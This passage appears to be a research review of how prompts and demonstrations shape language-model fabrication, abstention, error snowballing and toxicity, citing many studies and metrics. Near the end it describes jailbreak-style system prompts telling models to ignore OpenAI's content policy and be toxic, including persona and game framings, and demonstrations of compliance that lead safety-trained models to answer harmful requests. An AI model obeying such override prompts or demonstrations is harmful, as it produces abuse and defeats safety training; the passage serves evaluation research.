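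Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest that large models are more likely than small ones to follow consistently wrong labels, whether an annotator was careless or someone planted them. These experiments measured only outputs. The largest model that Halawi and colleagues examined internally was GPT-NeoX, and removing late attention heads from it didn't help. The five-head result comes only from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021.

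## Fabricated answers when the model lacks the knowledge

A model fabricates when it has no adequate answer and invents one, which can happen even when every demonstration in the prompt is correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn, and nothing in the prompt suggested any of them.

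Attention heads that copy false answers can cause a model to repeat an error in the prompt, which may look the same as fabricating an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing the passages that accompany a question. One version omits the answer, and another replaces it with a plausible wrong one. A model that gives the planted answer has probably repeated the prompt. If it gives a specific false answer that the passages don't support, it has probably invented the answer or learned it in training. Models can learn false answers this way because training text contains many misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

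### Counting errors and abstentions

Measuring fabrication takes at least three numbers. Suppose a model gets $N$ questions, answers $C$ of them correctly and $W$ wrongly, and abstains on (declines to answer) the remaining $A$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{abstention rate} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate among attempts} = \frac{W}{C+W}$$

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right.

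| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 0% |
| Guessing model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 36% |

The guessing model has the higher accuracy, although more than a third of its answers are false. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, a guess scores $p - k(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, and the guessing model scores 28 while the other model scores 60.

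A low error rate can be misleading, because a model can avoid errors by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Tests of abstention therefore mix answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 such datasets. Of these prompts, 44.7% were unanswerable.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) scores refusals by precision, the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable prompts, and recall, the share of unanswerable prompts that the model refuses. If there are 80 unanswerable prompts, and a model refuses 40 of them and needlessly refuses ten answerable ones, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

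Some of these abstentions may be justified, though. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes questions that have no answer from questions whose answer the model doesn't know. The question of Kalai's birthday has an answer, but "I don't know" would still have been DeepSeek-V3's best response. To count needless abstentions, an experimenter has to find out what the model would have answered if it hadn't abstained.

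### Demonstrations that always contain an answer

One proposed cause of fabrication is that ordinary demonstrations never show a question being declined. If all eight examples in a prompt have substantive answers, the model may infer that the ninth question needs one too. One test is to add an example whose answer is "I don't know", then count both the errors it prevents and the correct answers it suppresses.

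*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) describes few-shot prompts that include "I don't know" as an answer. The researchers kept the normal answer for questions the model got right in several few-shot prompts, and wrote "I don't know" (or "?" for Google's PaLM) for questions it mostly got wrong. They used these prompts to encourage abstention while preparing training data, so the method alone doesn't show how well the "I don't know" examples worked.

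*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that adding an unanswerable demonstration produced 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. Before the change, the models' answers to those questions had an average F1 of 0.701, where 1 is a perfect answer, compared with 0.745 for the questions they went on answering. Adjusting for differences between models reduced the gap to 0.035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

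About 207 of the lost answers (76%) had scored at least 0.5. This looks more like a general shift towards declining than an effect mainly on uncertain answers, which should have removed the worst answers first. Some new abstentions are also normal whenever a prompt changes, since two earlier additions to the same prompt had produced 134 and 96 without an unanswerable example. These counts cover only answerable questions, so they measure the harm from the extra demonstration but not its benefit.

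*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with several prompts on 817 questions written to tempt people into common misconceptions. The default prompt had six trivia questions with answers, including "What is the square root of banana?", answered with "I have no comment." The "helpful" prompt had the same six examples, preceded by an instruction to avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt had three examples that promoted conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

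Lin and colleagues counted an abstention as true, because it asserts nothing false, but as uninformative if the question had an answer. The last column gives the average truth score, from 0 to 1, on 380 questions that they had not tested on GPT-3 beforehand:

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | Truth score, untested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% | 0.315 |
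| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 0.284 |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 0.595 |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 0.157 |

The default and helpful prompts use the same demonstrations, so the added instruction must explain the difference in their results. It raised the share of true answers by 37.7 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points. Most of the other new true answers were abstentions. These replaced few true and informative answers, since GPT-3 had been answering most of these questions falsely.

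The default prompt seems to have made GPT-3 less truthful than no prompt, which suggests that one example of refusing a nonsense question does not teach a model to abstain from hard ones. But much of that gap comes from how Lin and colleagues chose their questions. They discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly under the default prompt, which lowers the score for that prompt in particular. On the 380 questions they did not filter this way, GPT-3's truth score with the default prompt was only slightly lower than its score with no prompt. The effects of the helpful and harmful prompts remained large.

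The harmful prompt says little about fabrication, because its own examples were false. GPT-3 may simply have continued in the same style.

These results come from a 2020 base model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reuses 100 TruthfulQA questions on newer models, but it supplies no evidence with them and counts abstention as the correct response to all of them. It therefore tests whether models follow an instruction to abstain and doesn't repeat the comparison of helpful and harmful prompts. In a separate 50-item test, such an instruction brought GPT-4o's hallucination rate to 0%, but the model also abstained needlessly on 10% of answerable items.

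### Guessing that comes from training

Even without demonstrations, a model may tend to answer questions when it lacks the knowledge. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements and that developers' grading methods then discourage models from saying "I don't know".

Their argument about pretraining compares generating statements with classifying them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. A language model can serve as a classifier if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Half the test statements for this classifier are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. If it misclassifies a share $c$ of them, then

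$$\text{share of generated statements that are errors} \;\geq\; 2c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the probability they have in the training data. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and $\delta$ is close to zero, at least 59% of the generated statements are errors.

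A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output does not resemble the training data, so its $\delta$ is close to 1 and the formula sets no useful limit. The result therefore applies to base models that imitate their training text well. Further training can still reduce errors by making a model abstain. For facts without a pattern, the expected error rate is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

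Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the errors that remain after later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which favours the guessing model in the example above. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the major tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

Training experiments support part of this argument, that a right-or-wrong reward can produce guessing. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with such a reward completely stopped abstaining, which led to many hallucinations. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy somewhat. It is harder to test whether public benchmarks had the same effect on commercial models,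 because that depends on how much developers optimise for them.

Because of its training, a model that fabricates answers after always-answering demonstrations may guess just as often zero-shot.

### Answers the model could not have given itself

Another proposal is that demonstrations might encourage fabrication when they contain answers the model hasn't learned. If an example gives the correct answer to a question about an obscure event, that answer may look to the model like any other plausible name, so the example might encourage it to produce plausible names. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, using Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 on questions with several right answers.

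To find out what a model knew, they had it answer candidate questions from the training set, with the five most similar training questions as demonstrations. They scored each response by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it gave. A score of 0 made a question "unknown", about 0.5 made it "half-known" and 1 made it "known". (One dataset, QUEST, had too few perfect scores, so they took the highest.) They then built prompts with five examples of one type. To keep relevance from affecting the comparison, they chose examples that were about equally similar to the rest of the training set. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

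| Model and dataset | Unknown | Random | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AmbigQA | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2, QAMPARI | 10.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 2, QUEST | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 20.3 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5, QAMPARI | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5, QUEST | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Half-known examples scored highest every time, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points over the next best set. On a score that also gives credit for partly matching names, they led in four of the six cases. Known examples beat unknown ones in four cases and lost in two. Lee and colleagues suggest that half-known examples prompt a model both to use its knowledge and to make educated guesses. This is possible, but differences this small are weak evidence for any explanation.

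They found a clearer trend when they kept the questions fixed and changed which correct answer each example showed. An example asking for a US president could name a famous one or an obscure one. They ranked the answers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. On all three datasets, Llama 2 scored higher when the examples showed more familiar answers. This may simply be because famous answers in the examples lead a model to give famous answers, which are more often right.

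The effect was larger on two sentence-pair tasks that need little factual knowledge. With six unknown examples, Llama 2 scored 72.2% on RTE and 62.7% on SNLI, compared with 79.1% and 68.6% with six known ones. Invented facts can't easily explain these gaps. Examples that a model gets wrong may be unusual or mislabelled, and either could make them poor demonstrations. On the school word problems in GSM8K, scores were slightly higher with unknown examples than with known ones (33.1% against 32.0%).

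None of these scores measures fabrication directly. F1 falls when a model invents a name, but also when it omits a correct one. The evidence that unknown examples lower accuracy is mixed, and it is still a hypothesis that they do so by encouraging the model to invent answers.

### Earlier mistakes as examples

In a long conversation, a model's own answers become part of the prompt, where its mistakes could act as demonstrations. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described a similar effect within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. Asked whether 10733 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and explained that it equals 3 × 3577. Asked separately whether 10733 is divisible by 3, it correctly said no.

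Across three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false explanations when it saw them alone, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models apparently knew enough to avoid many of these errors but stuck to an answer they had already given. But every explanation tested was false, so a tendency to reject claims would raise both figures. All the questions in a set also had the same correct answer ("yes" for every prime number, for example), so label bias may have caused some of the original mistakes.

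Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how earlier errors affect models by inserting them deliberately. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total.

Long tasks like this often fail even if the error rate never changes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To test whether mistakes also make the next step less reliable, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn relative to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. If the total should be 40 but the history shows 45, and the next number is 7, 52 counts as correct.

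The researchers replaced the model's earlier outputs with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was always the same length, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between error rates. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which shows that length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

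Three larger models without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the history contained more errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also removes the models' reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work out each new turn more independently. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not protect the other models, and telling them to check their answers only partly helped. Removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem.

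The task supplied every number the model needed, so these errors weren't invented facts. The experiment is good evidence that errors in the history cause more errors, but it doesn't show that one fabricated birthday makes the next more likely.

Errors may also carry over within a reasoning trace. *FoE* (2026) argues that later steps reuse a wrong value from an earlier step, and that correcting a later mistake usually fails while the original one remains. This is compatible with the Qwen3 result, which concerns errors from previous turns.

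Past errors have mixed effects on agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when a model with 360 million parameters saw a particular action fail, the probability it gave that action among the candidates rose from 9% to 86%. But *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. A mistake followed by its correction may be a useful example, although agents that recover twice may just be working on easier problems.

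Deleting mistakes from an agent's history isn't always safe, either. An agent that edits the wrong file leaves a record of the error in its history and the error itself in the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that experiments with inserted errors had no environment for the errors to damage, so they can't separate the effects of the record from those of the damage.

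### Missing knowledge or pressure to answer

These causes can be separated by asking the same question with and without the option to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions for which models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then scored about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. If they knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, so $k$ is 0.32. By this estimate, about a third of the abstentions were needless, and the rest reflected gaps in what the models could work out.

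Changing how long a model reasons gives similar evidence, because its stored knowledge stays the same. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that in two models, longer reasoning affected hallucinations mostly by changing whether the model attempted an answer. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, 95.0% of its new hallucinations were on questions it had previously declined. When longer reasoning removed hallucinations in Grok-3 mini, the model had declined to answer in 93.1% of cases instead of finding the right answer.

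Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at the model's scores just before its first word. They subtracted the highest score of any word that begins an abstention from the highest score of any other word:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{best answering word}} - z_{\text{best abstaining word}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a random answerable question had a higher $\Delta$ than a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, so $\Delta$ was informative about which questions to decline. Yet $\Delta$ was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

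Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is of control rather than knowledge. They traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of attention heads and MLPs. Earlier layers favour answering, and later layers push towards abstaining, often too weakly. A small classifier that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of $\Delta$ did, so the models contained some useful information that they did not use. But a signal that separates the two groups on average may be absent for many individual questions, so part of the 27% could still be a failure to detect that the question has no answer.

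To find out what demonstrations contribute, an experimenter could run each answerable query both ways:

| When the model must answer | When it may abstain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model knows the answer |
| Right | Abstains | Needless abstention |
| Wrong | Abstains | Missing knowledge, with an error avoided |
| Wrong | Wrong | Missing knowledge, with a tendency to answer anyway |

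A single right answer may be a lucky guess, so each run that forces an answer needs several attempts. The experimenter would then repeat the runs that permit abstention, changing the demonstrations but keeping the same instruction. If demonstrations that always give an answer lead the model to answer wrongly where it had abstained, they are adding pressure to answer. Running the same test with the known and unknown examples that Lee and colleagues built would show whether unknown examples make the model invent more answers or only lower its accuracy.

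## Toxic text and how a prompt produces it

Researchers can check an invented birthday against a record, but they have no such reference for toxicity, so most studies score it with a classifier, a separate model that rates how offensive a text is. The usual choice has been Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic.

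### RealToxicityPrompts and its measures

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced what became the standard test set. It contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scoring range. Each sentence is cut in half, and the model has to continue the first half, which serves as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by Perspective's score and 77,000 are not.

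These are sentence-completion prompts without demonstrations, so they can't be used to test how examples affect a model. Toxic words in a few-shot prompt may also have little to do with the tone of the answer. For example, a prompt for moderating comments might include eight abusive comments, each labelled "toxic", and require only a single harmless word as the answer.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. If $t_{ij}$ is the score of output $j$ for prompt $i$, and there are $N$ prompts, then

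$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, t_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \text{share of prompts with } \max_{j}\, t_{ij} \geq 0.5$$

Both measures describe the worst of 25 outputs, so they can be high even when toxic text is rare. If each output has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%.

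The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per output would produce that 50%. But a model that always wrote toxic text for half the prompts and never for the rest would also score 50%. Measuring how often a user would see toxic text requires the share of all outputs that are toxic, which HELM calls the toxic fraction.

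### Errors and silent changes in the scores

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements. The two agreed on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs, so the classifier was less reliable on the kind of text it was used to grade.

Some of Perspective's errors follow a pattern. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that such classifiers give overly high toxicity scores to text in African American English and to harmless sentences that mention a minority identity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence that Perspective mislabels counterspeech, which may quote the abuse it answers, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. Perspective also misses hateful text that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. It scores short texts without their context and ignores everything after the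 first 501 characters.

The meaning of a score of 0.5 is also unclear. Gehman and colleagues read the scores as probabilities, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scaled them on an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic text, while toxic text is much rarer in practice.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without always telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the text of the paper gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored at least 0.75, only about 5,000 still did.

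The changes also affected comparisons between models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, with lower places meaning more toxic text. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, had been published with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later.

Rescoring only the outputs leaves thousands of prompts in the "toxic" group that the newer classifier rates as harmless, which makes models look less toxic than they would if the prompts were rescored too. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all text in a comparison and publishing the outputs with the date of scoring. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million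 pieces of text so that others can keep studying them.

### What a single output misses

A better classifier would still miss rare failures if it was given only one output per prompt. Suppose a prompt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe reply. A single output will be safe 98% of the time, three outputs will all be safe 94% of the time, and 100 outputs will all be safe 13% of the time.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four safety-trained models, including GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on about 225 prompts covering many kinds of risk. With three outputs per prompt, 82% of model-prompt pairs showed no failures. Broadwater then collected 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness, and 20 to 50 at higher temperatures. Some prompts that had produced no failures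 at first now produced them occasionally, and models with similar scores in the three-output test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

Short tests underestimate the number of prompts that can cause a failure. Broadwater concludes that they underestimate how often models fail, but the average failure rate should be the same, apart from chance, whether each prompt is run once or 100 times. A single output per prompt can't show whether many prompts cause occasional failures or a few cause frequent ones. The study also counted safety failures in general, including incoherent replies, so its rates don't measure toxicity specifically.

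### Continuing the tone of the prompt

A model trained to predict text may write abuse simply because the prompt is abusive. To isolate this cause, one can vary the prompt's toxicity without instructing the model to be offensive. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on Google's GLaM, a family of base models. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and plotted the toxicity of the continuations against that of the prompts. The model's toxicity closely followed the prompt's, while the toxicity of the original human continuations fell slightly as the prompts became more toxic.

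The contrast with human writers comes partly from the dataset. A sentence could enter the high-scoring groups if either half was toxic, and usually only one half was. Sentences with mild openings therefore often have toxic endings, which raises the human curve at the low end. In an ordinary sample of text, more abuse might well follow an abusive opening. The rise in the model's curve is better evidence of the prompt's effect, although toxic prompts may also differ from the others in topic.

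Du and colleagues note that models sometimes repeat phrases from the prompt, which fits the copying account of in-context learning. If that account is right, offensive answers in the demonstrations should lead to offensive answers to the query. GLaM's toxicity curves don't test this, because every prompt was half a sentence, with no demonstrations.

### Obeying an instruction or a persona

A model may also write toxic text because someone asks for it. To isolate this cause, an experimenter keeps the half-sentences the same and changes only the instructions. In the 2023 DecodingTrust tests, Wang and colleagues used 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic half-sentences. The benign instructions told the model to be a helpful assistant and continue the text. The hostile ones added that it could ignore OpenAI's content policy and should preferably be toxic, rude and disrespectful. These are the toxicity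 probabilities over 25 outputs:

| Model | Instructions | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | None | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Benign | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | Benign | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

With non-toxic prompts, the hostile instructions raised GPT-4's toxicity probability from 0.3% to 100%. The instructions mention rude language but contain none, so GPT-4 can't have been continuing their tone. (GPT-3's 100% on toxic prompts is less informative. The dataset flags these prompts as especially challenging, and Gehman and colleagues had identified such prompts partly by testing GPT-3.)

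The benign rows show that tone still had an effect after safety training, but more toxic prompts did not always produce more toxic text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,200 new prompts that were more toxic on average than the originals. With the new prompts and benign instructions, toxicity probability fell from 31% to 19% for GPT-4 and from 32% to 13% for GPT-3.5. They suspect that the models refused more often when the offence was obvious.

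Researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 toxic half-sentences to complete under 33 hostile system prompts. Some prompts gave plain instructions, while others assigned the model a persona, turned the task into a game with points for offensive answers, or asked for a reply in the form of a program. Plain instructions produced the most toxic text on average, but the most effective individual prompt combined a persona with plain encouragement to be toxic. GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 on average, perhaps because it followed instructions more accurately.

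These results don't show how much a persona contributes by itself. Measuring that would require testing the same instruction with and without the persona. A few of the system prompts also included examples of toxic replies, which makes them closer to few-shot prompts, but they contained instructions to be toxic as well. The effect of the examples would have to be tested without those instructions.

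### Reproducing the training text

Models can write toxic text even without a toxic prompt or an instruction to do so. The "non-toxic" half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts are a weak test of this because many of them originally had toxic endings, so a model that predicted those endings well would score badly. Some of the innocuous prompts that led every model to write highly toxic text also contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, which may have been a clue to what came next.

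An empty prompt removes these clues. Gehman and colleagues gave five base models only a start-of-text marker, and all five had an expected maximum toxicity above 0.5 within 100 outputs. This shows that a model can produce toxic text without any cue from a user, but it doesn't show where the tendency comes from.

To test the role of training text, the researchers kept the prompts the same and trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents. One version got only non-toxic documents and the other only toxic ones. The first three columns give the toxicity probability over 25 outputs, and the last converts the empty-prompt figure into a rate per output:

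| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Empty prompt | Empty prompt, per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 48% | 33% | 1.6% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Further training on toxic text | 96% | 77% | 93% | 10% |

The type of training text affects toxicity, since the prompt was empty each time. Further training on non-toxic text reduced toxicity but did not eliminate it, perhaps because GPT-2 retained some of what it had learned from its original data. About 4.3% of the documents in that data scored as toxic.

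The size of the improvement is less certain. Hartmann and colleagues warn that errors can compound when researchers use one classifier both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model. If the classifier wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, for example, filtering can remove it from the training data, and the model's score will improve because it no longer writes in that dialect.

Banning offensive words reduced toxicity much less than retraining did. It lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 43%, so most of the toxicity did not depend on a short list of words.

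### Finding the responsible words in a prompt

These experiments compare groups of prompts. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for the words in a single prompt that make toxic output more likely. Their method works like this:

1. Run the prompt 100 times and count the toxic outputs. Continue only if there are more than five.
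2. Replace one word with underscores, run the new prompt 100 times, and count again. Do this for every word in turn.
3. If masking a word brings the count below five, report that word as an explanation.
4. If there are fewer than five explanations, mask combinations of the remaining words, trying small combinations first. Stop at five explanations or after 60 seconds.

Researchers ran the first 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts through Llama 3.1 8B and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, then analysed the prompts that most often led to toxic output. Most of the 1,000 prompts never did, and OLMo's overall rate of toxic output was 0.6%. But one unfinished political sentence led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with Llama and 3 of 100 with OLMo. Another led to toxic text in 19 of 100 runs with each model, so Llama wasn't more toxic on every prompt.

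The older measure would hide much of the difference between Llama and OLMo on the first prompt. At those rates, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 is almost 100% for Llama and 53% for OLMo. The two rates can't be compared directly with Perspective results because Goethals and colleagues used a different classifier.

Masking one word was usually enough to get below the threshold, and the word wasn't always obviously provocative. A prompt about a news site's article on the Confederate flag led Llama to write toxic text in 9 of 100 runs. Masking the first word, "Under", reduced that to none. The sentence may have depended on that word for its structure, or the underscores may have made the prompt look less like ordinary prose.

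Chance could also explain a drop in toxic outputs after a word is masked. If a prompt produces toxic output 6% of the time and masking has no effect, 100 new runs will give fewer than five toxic outputs about 28% of the time. Choosing the prompts with the highest counts makes a chance drop more likely, since some of those counts were high by luck and would fall on a second run even without a mask. Rerunning the original prompts unmasked would show how large a drop to expect from chance alone.

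Goethals and colleagues tested whether the words they found could provoke toxic text when used in new prompts. They asked another model to write prompts around five of these words, chosen at random. OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the five words came from anywhere in the most troublesome prompts. Both rates are well above the 0.6% baseline, but the 0.7-point difference is small relative to the standard deviations (15.7 and 13.6 points). The method may therefore work little better than collecting words from troublesome prompts.

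The toxicity test covers only sentence-completion prompts, but the method could also work on few-shot prompts. In another test, on the sentiment of stories, Goethals and colleagues masked whole sentences instead of words. Masking one demonstration at a time would show which one, if any, caused a toxic answer.

### Safe demonstrations in dialogue

Demonstrations can also make a model's replies safer. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested this with few-shot prompts in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*. Each demonstration was a short conversation in which one person made an unsafe remark and the other replied constructively. For each new remark, the system searched a collection of 42,000 such conversations, put up to ten of them in the prompt, and had the model write the next reply. For a sexist remark, the search would ideally find good replies to other sexist remarks.

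The researchers tested OPT, LLaMA and Vicuna models. The share of safe replies generally rose with the number of demonstrations. These results are for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT on DiaSafety, a set of about 1,000 remarks that tend to provoke unsafe replies. The demonstrations came from a different dataset. The last column shows how often GPT-3.5 preferred a method's replies in comparisons with the others:

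| Method | Safe, main classifier | Safe, Perspective | Preferred by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 57.8% | 74.4% | 42.9% |
| Ten similar demonstrations | 77.6% | 89.3% | 69.1% |
| Training on safe replies | 74.2% | 94.5% | 41.9% |
| Self-Debias | 67.2% | 85.3% | 51.8% |
| Director | 79.8% | 97.5% | 43.0% |

Self-Debias and Director adjust the model's word choices as it writes. Self-Debias uses what the model has learned about toxic text, while Director uses a trained safety classifier. Ten demonstrations, which require no training, did almost as well as Director by the main classifier's scores but worse by Perspective's. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective wrongly flagged replies that discussed the offensive remark in order to reject it, because it scored each reply without the rest of the conversation.

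Human evaluators also compared replies from the 30-billion-parameter OPT with and without demonstrations. On DiaSafety, they found the reply with demonstrations more prosocial in 57% of comparisons and the one without more prosocial in 14%, with the rest tied. They also found the replies with demonstrations more engaging, by 54% to 27%. But on remarks from the dataset that supplied the demonstrations, they found the replies without demonstrations more engaging, by 46% to 35%. This last result conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that demonstrations made the replies safer without reducing their quality.

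The order of the demonstrations did not affect safety or quality, unlike in many classification tasks. Choosing similar conversations as demonstrations helped on the dataset they came from, but on DiaSafety one of the methods for finding similar conversations was not clearly better than random choice. Even random demonstrations reduced toxicity substantially, which suggests that models learn a general way of replying more than answers to specific insults.

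However, some of the gain may come from the dialogue format. Using ordinary, friendly conversations as demonstrations would help separate the effect of the format from that of the constructive replies. If the gain comes from the constructive replies, harmful replies should have the opposite effect, as when examples of compliance lead a model to answer harmful requests or an attacker plants malicious demonstrations.

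The conversations in these tests had at most two turns, while real ones may become unsafe only after many. The method also needs a collection of good replies, which people may have to write. It adds demonstrations to every prompt, even when the user's remark is harmless, but this didn't seem to make the replies worse. On a set of harmless conversations, the share of safe replies from the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT rose from 83.2% to 89.9%, and a measure of reply quality for the 13-billion-parameter version rose slightly.

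## Examples that change whether a model refuses

Example replies in a prompt can make a model's own replies safer if they are constructive, or less safe if they are harmful. If the demonstrations show an assistant answering harmful requests, a safety-trained model may answer a harmful query that it would otherwise refuse. It is less clear whether the model learns from them that the assistant answers everything or, more narrowly, that it answers harmful requests. Prompts that contain only harmful demonstrations can't distinguish between these possibilities.

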